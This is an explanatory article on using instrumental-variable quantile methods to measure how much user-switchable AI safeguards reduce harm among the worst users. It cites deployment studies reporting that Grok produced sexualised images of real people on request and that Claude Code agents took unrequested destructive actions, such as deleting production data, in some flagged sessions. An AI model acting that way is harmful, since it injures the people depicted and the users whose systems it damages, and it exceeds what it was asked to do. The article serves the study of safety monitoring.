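# Instrumental-variable quantile methods for measuring AI safeguards that users can switch off

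## The problem of measuring the worst cases when users choose the safeguard

Instrumental-variable quantile methods are statistical techniques for estimating how a treatment changes the extremes of an outcome, as well as its middle, when people choose whether to take the treatment. Economists developed them for questions such as how a job-training programme affects the earnings of the lowest-paid workers when workers decide whether to enrol. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they let users switch off a safeguard, meaning a filter, a classifier or an approval step that reduces harmful outputs or actions. To estimate how far the safeguard lowers the harm done by the worst-behaved users, a developer has only logs from users who chose whether to keep it on. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of these methods to an AI safeguard. The theory comes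 from econometrics and the facts about AI products come from separate deployment studies, so combining them takes some care.

### Why an average can hide the worst users

A few users often produce much of the harm. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) sampled public conversations with Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, over five weeks of early 2026. They looked for cases in which Grok made a sexualised image of a real person at a user's request. The person shown was almost always someone other than the requester. Of the 19,998 users who asked for an image of any kind, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case. Nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 cases (20.3%), or about 34 each. These counts cover only the sampled conversations, so the true counts per user are presumably higher.

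A filter that stopped every user who had exactly one case and did nothing to the 170 who had two or more would remove 669 cases and cut the average per user by 44%. It would look good on a dashboard, even though the nine heaviest users would have as many cases as before.

Other products show related patterns, though not always in harm itself. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely triggered most classifiers, while a small number in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot distorts a user's beliefs, values or actions,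 in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. That figure counts conversations, not users, so it doesn't show whether a few users account for most of the severe cases.

Rare harmful outputs matter when a model handles many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output gives one harmful output a day on average at a million queries a day. A user can also reach these rare outputs just by repeating a request. When the researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models repeatedly, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in its single most likely reply, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 tries.

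Quantiles describe such users well. For a share s between 0 and 1, the s-th quantile of harm is the smallest level y such that at least a share s of users have harm no greater than y. The 99.9th percentile is the quantile at s = 0.999, the level that at most one user in a thousand exceeds. In the Grok sample, the 95th percentile is zero because 95.8% of users had no confirmed case. The 99.9th percentile is the harm level of about the twentieth-worst user, who must be one of the 170 repeat requesters, so the imaginary filter would not change it.

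### Two outcomes for each user, of which the log holds one

Measuring a safeguard's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. D is 1 if the safeguard applies to a user and 0 if it does not. The user's potential outcomes are Y1, the number of harmful outputs with the safeguard over a fixed period such as a month, and Y0, the number without it over the same period. The log contains Y1 for users with D = 1 and Y0 for everyone else, so it never contains both for the same user. The notation also assumes that one user's safeguard does not affect other users' harmful outputs. This assumption fails when someone finds a way around the filter and posts it on a forum.

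The quantile treatment effect is the difference between the same quantile of Y1 and of Y0:

QTE(s) = q₁(s) − q₀(s),

where q₁(s) and q₀(s) are the s-th quantiles of the two distributions. A negative value means that the safeguard lowers harm at that point. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, give a worked case from a randomised trial of a labour-market programme with 445 participants. Average earnings rose by about $1,790. The effect was zero at the 10th percentile, $1,040 at the median and $2,780 at the 90th percentile, so the average describes hardly anybody. The standard error at the 90th percentile was $1,970, however, and a safeguard study would need a point much further out than that.

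A fall in the 99.9th percentile may not match the fall in harm from the particular users who were above it, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that, of 10,000 users, twenty produce 100 harmful outputs each without a safeguard and the rest produce none. The 99.9th percentile is then 100. Suppose it is 50 with the safeguard. The same twenty users may now produce 50 each, or they may have given up entirely while twenty others, whom the refusals annoyed into looking for workarounds, went from none to 50 each. The distribution of harmful outputs with the safeguard is the same in both cases. As Athey and Imbens explain, even a very large experiment recovers only the distributions of Y0 and Y1, not how individual users move between them.

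An assumption about ranks would close the gap. A user's rank is his or her position, from 0 to 1, in the distribution of harm across users, and rank invariance holds if every user has the same rank with and without the safeguard. Under rank invariance, the change in the 99.9th percentile is also the change for the user at that percentile. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a study of loans with compulsory instalments, shows how much this assumption can affect a result. Without assumptions about ranks, the data show only that at least 28% of borrowers gain from the compulsory terms, but under rank invariance the share rises to about 90%.

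The distinction matters for some questions but not others. Athey and Imbens argue that a policymaker choosing one regime for everybody needs only the two distributions. The same applies to a developer deciding whether to make a filter compulsory. The two distributions are not enough for a moderator who wants to know how the filter affected nine particular accounts.

### Confounding by choice, and instruments

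If developers assigned safeguards by lottery and users could not switch them off, comparing the two groups' percentiles would be enough. When users can switch them off, that comparison no longer isolates the safeguard's effect. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces the distinction between assigned and chosen treatments to the origins of statistics and econometrics. Statisticians started from field experiments, in which the experimenter chose the fertiliser for each plot of land. Econometricians started from people who make choices in their own interest, such as the hunters and fishermen in a 1951 model by the economist A. D. Roy, who each choose the occupation in which they catch more. Comparing the two groups' catches mixes the effect of the occupation with differences between the people who chose it.

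Someone who means to make abusive images has the most reason to turn off an image generator's filter, so intent drives both the choice and the harm, a problem called confounding. Ordinary quantile regression compares percentiles between people with and without a treatment after adjusting for recorded characteristics. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Wüthrich (2020) note in *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* that, under confounding, this method fails to recover the causal effect even in very large samples. Adjustment helps only as far as the records capture what drove the choice, and most logs don't record intent. The bias can also run the other way. A programmer whose coding agent works on live systems may keep the approval step because the work is dangerous, and a simple comparison would then make the step look worse than it is.

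An instrument, written Z, is something that changes whether the safeguard applies but has no other link to harm. Suppose the developer of a coding assistant tosses a coin for each new account to decide whether the approval step starts on (Z = 1) or off (Z = 0), and users can then change the setting. The toss is unrelated to users' intentions. It must also change actual use of the approval step by a fair amount, or we can learn little from it, and it must affect harm only through the approval step. Imbens calls this last condition, the exclusion restriction, the most critical and typically the most controversial. It would fail here if the default-on version also displayed a warning about misuse that deterred some users by itself.

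Each user falls into one of four types, according to what he or she would do under either default:

- A complier leaves the approval step however it came, on or off.
- A never-taker turns it off on the first day if it came on, and leaves it off otherwise.
- An always-taker works for a firm that requires approvals, and turns the step on if it came off.
- A defier would have turned it on unprompted, but resents having it imposed and switches it off when it is the default.

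*Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) models defiers as people who dislike the nudge itself. Most instrumental-variable work assumes that there are no defiers, an assumption known as monotonicity.

If there are no defiers, we can work out the shares of the other types by counting. Imbens shows this with an experiment in which researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter urging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. Among patients whose physician got no letter, 18.9% were vaccinated anyway, and these are the always-takers. Among patients whose physician got the letter, 69.2% were not vaccinated, and these are the never-takers. The remaining 11.9% are compliers. We cannot tell exactly which patients are compliers, because a vaccinated patient whose physician got the letter might be a complier or an always-taker.

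The analysis is simpler when nobody with Z = 0 can get the treatment, which is called one-sided noncompliance. *Profiling Compliers in Instrumental Variables Designs* (2021) notes that monotonicity then holds by design. There are also no always-takers, so everyone is either a complier or a never-taker.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. An image generator gives a new filter to a random half of its accounts. The filter is on by default, but users can switch it off. The other half cannot get the filter, so noncompliance is one-sided. 80% of users are compliers and 20% are never-takers. Harm is a monthly score that counts harmful images. In the upper tail, the probability that harm without the filter exceeds y is 1/y² for a complier and 9/y² for a never-taker. The filter halves every complier's harm.

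Setting 1/y² equal to 0.001 gives a 99.9th percentile of 31.6 for compliers without the filter. With the filter, their harm is half as large, so the chance of exceeding y is 1/(2y)² and the percentile is 15.8. For never-takers, setting 9/y² equal to 0.001 gives 94.9.

| 99.9th percentile of harm | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers (80% of users) | 31.6 | 15.8 |
| Never-takers (20% of users) | 94.9 | no data |

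Comparing users who kept the filter with those who switched it off overstates its effect, because the users who switch it off would cause more harm even if nobody had the filter. Among accounts that received the filter, the 99.9th percentile of harm is 15.8 for users who kept it and 94.9 for those who switched it off, a difference of 79.1, or a factor of six. The filter lowered the compliers' percentile by only 15.8, a factor of two. The remaining factor of three comes from the difference between the two groups of users. A sample ten times as large would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

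Comparing the two randomly chosen halves, whatever their members did with the switch, avoids this trap. Across all users, the 99.9th percentile is 51.0 in the half without the filter and 44.7 in the half that received it. This fall of 6.3 is the causal effect of offering a filter that people can refuse. The developer cannot use it to predict what would happen if users could not switch the filter off. That prediction requires the value missing from the table, which is the harm that never-takers would do with the filter on. Their harm matters because, where the filter is on by default, they make up nine in ten of the users above any high level of harm. No log contains the missing value, since never-takers never have the filter on.

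Econometricians take three approaches to the empty cell. Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013) argue in *Quantile Models with Endogeneity* that an instrument can recover the effect on everyone, including never-takers, if users' ranks with and without the treatment are similar enough, a condition they call rank similarity. Abadie, Angrist and Imbens (2002) developed the complier approach for quantiles, which measures the effect only among users whose treatment choice the instrument changes and so leaves out the never-takers. The bounds approach reports the whole range of effects consistent with the data and the assumptions the analyst can defend. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) uses it for a case in which rank similarity is too strong an assumption.

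These views differ on three questions about deployed AI systems. The first is whether there is an instrument. Without one, these methods can't estimate the effect on everyone or the effect on compliers, and any range for the effect is wider. The second is whether ranks persist when a safeguard comes on, because extending results from compliers to everyone depends on it. The third is whether the tail can be estimated at all, since among ten thousand never-takers only about ten lie above the 99.9th percentile.

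## What deployment records show about user choice and rare harm

In the invented example, each user controlled one filter and could only leave it on or turn it off. Real products divide that control among developers, users, employers and parents, and some offer more than two settings. The motives of whoever chose the setting confound the comparison, so an analyst working with a log first has to find out who that was.

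### Who sets the safeguard

According to Google's developer guide *Safety settings*, developers who build apps on Gemini set the adjustable filters by choosing a blocking threshold for each category of harm, such as harassment or dangerous content. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, always apply. People who use an app can't change its filters unless the developer builds in a control. Without one, everyone using the app has the same D, so a study of 50 such apps contains only 50 choices, even if millions of people use them.

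Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose how its actions are checked unless their employer has fixed the setting. They can approve each action by hand, use "auto mode", in which a classifier checks actions and blocks the dangerous ones, or bypass these checks. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes how parents can link to their teenager's ChatGPT account, with the teenager's permission, and adjust how the model responds. In this case, D depends on how worried the parents are and what the teenager wants.

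Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to let it act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Manual approval was the default then, so part of the rise may come from users taking time to change the setting. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who quit earlier. By the summer of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. When the agent did ask for permission, users approved 97% of the requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users approve them without reading.

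These figures are hard to summarize with a single D for each user. People can change mode between sessions or in the middle of one, so an analyst who wants one monthly value has to decide how to code a user who approved actions by hand on Monday and bypassed everything on Friday. Users with D = 0 may also still be watching the agent. Anthropic found that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which suggests that some experienced users had replaced approval with another kind of supervision.

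Experience may also be a confounder. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, an instruction from a novice led to about five agent actions and one from an expert to about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. Expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with the tool, but if the two go together, experienced users would give the agent more chances to do damage and also direct it better. These figures don't show which effect matters more. There is also little evidence on how carefully such users check the actions they still have to approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, lists as an open question whether developers who grant more autonomy also approve actions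 more carefully.

### Severe harm in flagged sessions

Claude Code data also provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of outcomes. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one from 0 to 10 on severity and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a production database (the live data of a running service) scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

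Users chose their mode, and auto mode was not yet the default, so this comparison doesn't establish that auto mode cut severe harm by 62%. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions by hand when they make high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may look worse only because the work is more dangerous. Task length biases the comparison in the other direction, because auto mode suits long unattended tasks, which have more steps that can go wrong.

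The restriction to flagged sessions is just as serious, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. If, to use invented numbers, each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, severe unrequested harm would have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate per session. The ordering reverses whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4). Anthropic's post doesn't include the two flagging rates or cover harm in sessions that the pipeline failed to flag.

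Finally, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Companies with valuable code may be less willing to share data and may also have more to lose from a bad command, so the comparison could miss some of the accounts where severe harm is most likely. The comparison within the sample could also be biased. If the most cautious people both approve commands by hand and refuse to share data, the manual users left in the sample are less careful than manual users in general.

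Even a perfect version of this comparison would not measure the effect of switching a safeguard off, because manual approval and auto mode are both safeguards, and the comparison leaves out bypass mode, which is the closest thing to Y0. It also leaves out harm that users asked for, so it is of little use for studying deliberate misuse. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, which may well be right, since results from a separate test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not choose their mode, also favoured auto mode.

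### How rare the harms are, and how they spread across users

Severe harms are rare in existing records. Sharma and colleagues found severe "reality distortion potential", such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. A developer can learn little about the worst-behaved users from these figures, because the first screening step removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. The figures count conversations, not users, because privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts.

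A rate per user can differ considerably from a rate per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in a given week, possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for about 0.07% of active users and in 0.01% of messages, figures that Raicu quotes in *About chatbot psychosis*. This signal concerns the user's state of mind, not harm done by the model, and OpenAI calls such figures rough estimates, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out. The rate per user is higher because one message in a week is enough to count someone. Neither figure shows how many such messages a typical affected user sent.

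The best data on the spread across users concern health advice. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, and had a model rate the safety of 15,555 health conversations. It rated between 20.6% and 26.3% of them as high-risk, depending on the country. Between 51.6% and 61.7% of users who had asked about health received at least one high-risk answer. This harm is common and widespread, unlike the sexualised images on Grok, where 4.2% of users had any case. Some of the spread arises because people have several conversations. If each conversation had an independent 20% chance of being high-risk, someone with four conversations would have a 59% chance of at least one. The share of users with at least one case therefore depends heavily on how much people use the chatbot,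 and it doesn't measure how many cases the worst-affected users had.

Harmful posts are much more concentrated among AI agents that post for themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found that ten of its 30,528 authors produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items. The account with the most such items (22,447) ranked first because it posted more, although they made up only 35% of its output, compared with 63–65% for several others in the top ten. This account is the worst if Y is a count, but not if Y is a share, and a safeguard could easily lower one without lowering the other. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) describes a milder pattern among human users of social media, in which average toxicity is skewed but a significant fraction of users post something toxic.

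Public chatbot logs could fill the gap, but they identify people poorly. WildChat, the best-known collection, holds conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. It records a hashed IP address for each user instead of an account. A few people dominate the data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that fiction makes up 34% of a WildChat sample, but only 7.1% if each user contributes a single conversation. The usual way of cleaning such data also makes it less useful for studying extremes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, including every address with more than 161 conversations. This excluded 3,099 addresses, or 0.17% of the total, and 677,000 conversations, about a fifth. The exclusion makes sense for a study of typical users, but if the heaviest users are also the most harmful, it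 could remove everyone above the 99.9th percentile of harm.

Nobody appears to have published the upper percentiles of harmful outputs per user for an AI product, with separate figures for users with and without a safeguard. The Grok counts come closest, but they include no comparison between safeguard settings.

### When the safeguard changes the record

So far we have treated the harm outcome as a number read from a log. A safeguard can change that number without changing harm, because it affects what gets logged.

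Gemini's filters show how this happens. If a filter blocks a response, the developer's app does not receive the text. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers apps built with its Firebase tools, each response comes with ratings of how likely it is to be harmful when a filter is active, but not when the filter is set to "off". A developer who uses these ratings to measure harm will therefore have data for Y1 and none for Y0. Another setting, BLOCK_NONE, blocks nothing but still returns the ratings, so it provides a far better comparison group than "off", which lets the same content through.

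If a filter blocks every output its classifier rates above a threshold, a developer who counts harmful outputs with the same classifier and threshold will always find none among those delivered. Any harmful outputs that got through are ones the classifier misjudged, so finding them requires a separate judge.

The developer must also decide how to record blocked outputs. Suppose a light user and a heavy user each receive 100 outputs a month without a filter. Ten of the light user's outputs are harmful, and 90 of the heavy user's are. The filter blocks nine in ten harmful outputs and nothing else, and neither user changes behaviour.

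| How the log treats a blocked output | Light user's harmful share | Heavy user's harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, so nothing to block | 10% | 90% |
| Counts it as harmful | 10% | 90% |
| Counts it as harmless | 1% | 9% |
| Leaves it out | 1.1% (1 of 91) | 47% (9 of 19) |

The first convention makes a good filter look useless, and can even make it look harmful, since a user who rephrases a blocked request five times adds five entries to the log. The choice between the other two hardly affects the light user's share of harmful outputs, but the heavy user's share is 9% under one and 47% under the other, so a careless choice distorts the upper percentiles most. Counts are safer than shares here because the heavy user has nine harmful outputs under either of these two conventions, which is the correct count if Y means harmful outputs that reached someone.

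The Claude Code comparison may have a similar problem. If a blocked action is enough to flag a session, auto mode adds flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, and its 2.4% would be lower for that reason alone.

Safeguards can also drive people away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how users react when a chatbot refuses a request. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. A user who leaves produces no more harmful outputs in that log, so Y falls for that product, but total harm may not fall if the user gets the same output from a competitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make a related point about public databases of AI incidents, where raw counts mix the tendency to report an incident, the amount of use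 and the harm per use, all of which a safeguard can change at once.

### How false flags swamp a rare harm

Developers can't read every output, so they rely on classifiers. When a harm is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of a million outputs (0.1%) are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of them correctly flags 900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless outputs, that adds 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

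Now suppose that a safeguard halves the number of harmful outputs, to 500. The classifier flags 450 of them and 9,995 harmless ones, for a total of 10,445 flags, which is 4% fewer than without the safeguard. A developer who tracked flags would conclude that the safeguard has almost no effect.

For an average there is a standard correction, which subtracts the false flags that we expect:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

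With the figures above, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. If the developer assumes 1.05% when it is really 1%, the estimate drops to 0.00044, less than half the true rate. The error rates may also differ between the two groups, because a filter removes the obvious cases and leaves the ones that are hard to classify. A developer who uses one catch rate for both groups will then undercount Y1 and overstate the benefit.

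Percentiles are even harder to estimate because false flags accumulate among the heaviest users. A user with 10,000 harmless outputs a month gets about 100 false flags, while a user with 200 outputs, 20 of them harmful, gets about 20 flags, nearly all correct. Ranking by flags makes the harmless user look five times worse. The 99.9th percentile of flags would therefore mostly reflect heavy use, and subtracting an average error rate does not correct the ranking.

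Real labels disagree enough for this to matter. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations that people had shared from five chatbot platforms, 3.0% or 5.8% of conversations had a toxic response, depending on the detection method. Kireyev used two models to label whether a response was a refusal, a simpler question than whether it was harmful, and their labels matched 89% of the time. Labels also depend on the information the judge has about the user, since advice on fasting, for example, may be fine in general but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier chats, it changed about a quarter of its low-risk ratings to high-risk.

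### The closest published studies

Searches of preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found no study that applied instrumental variables or quantile treatment effects to the logs of an AI safeguard, but several studies come close in different ways.

Kireyev's study is the closest in subject. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev matched such conversations in public logs and compared what users did next, treating refusal as nearly random among similar prompts. Because this is matching rather than an instrument, it fails if an unrecorded feature of the prompt affects both the refusal and the user's reaction. Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message, not harm, and reported an average.

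*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) is the closest study in method. It uses the fact that a platform becomes much more likely to delete a comment once a classifier's score passes a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold are nearly the same, so the jump works like an instrument for deletion. The researchers then checked whether the commenter broke the rules again, for example within seven days. The study has a real safeguard and a real measure of bad behaviour, but people, not an AI system, wrote the comments. It also measured rule-breaking by counting the platform's later interventions, so it depends on the platform's own record of harm.

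Researchers already use instruments to study AI products. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses random access to an AI assistant at Alibaba as an instrument for how much customer-service staff used it, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) does the same for bedtime reminders on a video platform. Both estimate average effects among compliers. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note that random assignment to different algorithms can serve as an instrument for the content users see, though their own method doesn't need an instrument and concerns features such as friendliness. A freeCodeCamp tutorial, *Instrumental variables for LLM routing in Python*, shows how to use rate limits as an instrument for which model answers a query.

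In *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025) use generative models to estimate the whole distribution of an outcome under a treatment, which lets them calculate quantile effects directly. They tested the method on simulated data, then applied it to the link between a country's institutions and its economic development.

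## The Chernozhukov–Hansen view: recover the effect on everyone from stable ranks

The table in the invented example has one empty cell, the harm that never-takers would do with the filter on. *An IV Model of Quantile Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov and Hansen, 2005) proposed a model that fills it. Economists now call this model instrumental variable quantile regression, or IVQR. It uses compliers to estimate how the filter changes harm at each rank, then applies the same change to never-takers at that rank.

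The main advantage of IVQR is that it estimates the effect on the whole population, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to make a filter compulsory. It also places almost no restrictions on how users choose their treatment. They may switch a filter off out of malice, curiosity, irritation at a false alarm or any mixture of motives, and the analyst doesn't have to model any of them.

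Abadie, Angrist and Imbens built the complier approach for treatments with two values, but Chernozhukov and Hansen show that IVQR can handle treatments with more, as long as the instrument has at least as many values as the treatment. A study of Claude Code's three modes would therefore need at least three randomly assigned defaults. The treatment can also be continuous. In an application to a New York fish market, the treatment was the price of fish, and a 1% rise in price cut the quantity sold by about 2% when demand was low but by 0.5% when demand was high.

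All of this requires the analyst to assume rank similarity, a condition on how the treatment affects people's relative positions.

### The five conditions

Econometricians write τ for the share called s earlier. The τ-th quantile of harm in state d is q(τ, d), so q(0.999, 1) is the 99.9th percentile of harm if every user had the filter. U1 and U0 are a user's ranks with and without the filter. Each condition applies among users with the same recorded characteristics, X, such as country or account type, but the formulas omit X for brevity.

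Chernozhukov and colleagues list five conditions, which translate to the filter as follows.

- A1, potential outcomes: Y_d = q(U_d, d), where U_d is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and q never falls as the rank rises. If we know a user's rank and whether the filter is on, we know how much harm the user does, and users with higher ranks do at least as much harm as those below them.
- A2, independence: U1 and U0 are each independent of Z. The coin toss that decides who gets the filter has nothing to do with how harmful a user would be in either state, and it affects harm only through the filter.
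- A3, selection: D = δ(Z, V), where V stands for everything hidden that bears on the user's choice and δ can be any function. V might include bad intentions, an employer's rule and a dislike of settings menus.
- A4, rank similarity: among users with the same Z and V, U1 and U0 have the same distribution. If we take users who choose for the same reasons, their ranks with the filter on look like their ranks with it off, though individual users may move up or down.
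- A5, observables: the log holds D, Z and Y, where Y is Y1 for users with the filter and Y0 for the rest.

A1 is close to a definition, because quantiles can describe any outcome. A3 and A5 restrict very little. A2 is the usual requirement on an instrument, but it is slightly weaker than the complier approach's version because it allows the instrument to be related to V. Suppose the log records the wrong default for some older accounts, and owners of older accounts are also more likely to change their settings. The recorded default is then related to V, but A2 still holds if the age of an account is unrelated to harm.

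That leaves A4 as the demanding condition. It is weaker than rank invariance, which requires each user to have exactly the same rank with and without the filter. Chernozhukov and Hansen describe each person as having an underlying level, with random "slippages" away from it in each state. Two equally determined users may end a month at different ranks because one found a prompt that worked. A4 permits this if the slippages have the same distribution with and without the filter.

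The condition does imply that people choose without knowing their own slippage. A worker who enrols in a training course usually can't know how it will turn out, but a user who can switch a filter on and off may know quite well, having tried the same request both ways. This part of the condition therefore looks less plausible for software than for the programmes economists had in mind.

### From the conditions to an equation

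We want an equation in which the two percentiles are the only unknowns and everything else is in the log. Let U_D be a user's rank in the state they chose, so U_D = U1 if D = 1 and U_D = U0 if D = 0. Take all users with the same value z of the instrument. The proof in Chernozhukov and Hansen then goes as follows.

1. Sort these users into groups with the same V. The overall probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, so P(U_D ≤ τ | Z = z) is the average over v of P(U_D ≤ τ | Z = z, V = v).
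2. Within a group, everyone makes the same choice, because A3 makes D a function of z and v. U_D is therefore U1 for the whole group or U0 for the whole group.
3. By A4, U1 and U0 have the same distribution within the group. We can replace U_D with U0 whichever choice the group made, which gives P(U0 ≤ τ | Z = z, V = v).
4. Averaging over the groups again gives P(U0 ≤ τ | Z = z).
5. By A2, U0 doesn't depend on Z, and since ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this probability is τ.

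So P(U_D ≤ τ | Z) = τ. If harm rises strictly with rank, a user's rank is at most τ exactly when the user's harm is at most q(τ, D), and we can rewrite the result in terms of harm:

P(Y ≤ q(τ, D) | Z) = τ.

For the 99.9th percentile, this means comparing each user who has the filter on with the 99.9th percentile of Y1, and each user who has it off with the 99.9th percentile of Y0. One user in a thousand then exceeds the threshold, both in the half of accounts that were given the filter and in the half that were not. Ordinary quantile regression instead assumes that one in a thousand exceeds the threshold both among users who have the filter on and among users who have it off. That assumption fails when the worst users are the ones who switch it off.

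The final step fails if many users experience the same amount of harm, for example when most experience none. The equation then becomes a set of inequalities, which fall under the bounds approach.

### Solving the invented example

The example has two unknowns, q₀ = q(0.999, 0) and q₁ = q(0.999, 1), and two equations, one for each half of the accounts.

In the half that cannot get the filter, everyone has D = 0. The probability of exceeding q₀ must be 0.001:

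0.8 × 1/q₀² + 0.2 × 9/q₀² = 2.6/q₀² = 0.001,

which gives q₀ = 51.0.

In the half that received the filter, we hold compliers to q₁ and never-takers to q₀:

0.8 × 1/(2q₁)² + 0.2 × 9/q₀² = 0.001.

Never-takers above 51.0 make up 0.00069 of all users in this half, which leaves 0.00031 for compliers above q₁. Solving for q₁ gives 25.5, so if everyone had the filter on, its estimated effect on the 99.9th percentile would be 25.5 − 51.0 = −25.5. This is about four times as large as the effect of offering a filter that people can refuse (−6.3), and much smaller than the gap of 79.1 between users who kept the filter and users who switched it off.

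A formula in Wüthrich (2019), *A closed-form estimator for quantile treatment effects with endogeneity*, shows where the never-takers' missing outcomes come from. Suppose we want to know what share of all users would exceed a harm level of 25.5 with the filter on. Among compliers, the share is 1 in 2,600. Without the filter, the same share of compliers exceeds 51.0, so 25.5 with the filter corresponds to 51.0 without it. Among never-takers, 9 in 2,600 exceed 51.0 without the filter, and the formula assigns them the same share above 25.5 with it. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.8 × 1/2,600 + 0.2 × 9/2,600, or exactly one in a thousand.

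Repeating this at other levels fills the empty cell in the earlier table. The never-takers' 99.9th percentile would fall from 94.9 to 47.4, because the filter halves compliers' harm and the formula applies the same reduction to never-takers. But no never-taker was observed using the filter. If never-takers would get around it completely, the true percentile with the filter on for everyone would be 44.7 instead of 25.5, and the log would be identical.

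### What one percentile requires

Rank similarity covers the whole distribution of ranks, but step 3 of the proof uses only the probability that a rank is at most τ. Chernozhukov and Hansen state only the full condition, though their proof needs only this weaker one. For the 99.9th percentile, each type of user must have the same chance of being among the worst 0.1% with and without the filter. In the example, that chance is 0.04% for a complier and 0.35% for a never-taker.

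This narrower condition is much weaker than it first appears. The filter can reshuffle everyone below the 99.9th percentile without affecting the result, so mildly badly behaved users can react to it in different ways. The filter can also change who is at the top. In the earlier example, twenty heavy users gave up and twenty annoyed users took their place. The condition allows this if the newcomers include as many compliers and as many never-takers as the group they replaced.

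With one-sided noncompliance, checking a single type is enough. By definition, 0.1% of all users are among the worst 0.1% in either state, so if the compliers' chance of being among them is the same in both states, the never-takers' chance must be too. The condition therefore requires only that never-takers, as a group, would make up the same share of the worst 0.1% if everyone had the filter as they do when nobody has it. In the example, that share is 69%. A developer can't check this from the log, but can consider other evidence, such as how skilled and determined these users are.

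A developer who wants the effect at several percentiles needs the condition to hold at each of them.

### Three meanings of monotonicity

Economists use "monotonicity" for three different conditions in this area, so readers can easily mistake an objection to one of them for an objection to IVQR as a whole.

In A1 it means that harm rises with rank. IVQR requires this, and apart from the problem of ties it holds by construction.

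The complier approach assumes that there are no defiers. IVQR does not require this. Suppose 10% of a coding assistant's users are defiers. In step 2 of the proof, they have D = 0 in one half of the accounts and D = 1 in the other, and step 3 treats them like everyone else. The proof still holds as long as they satisfy rank similarity.

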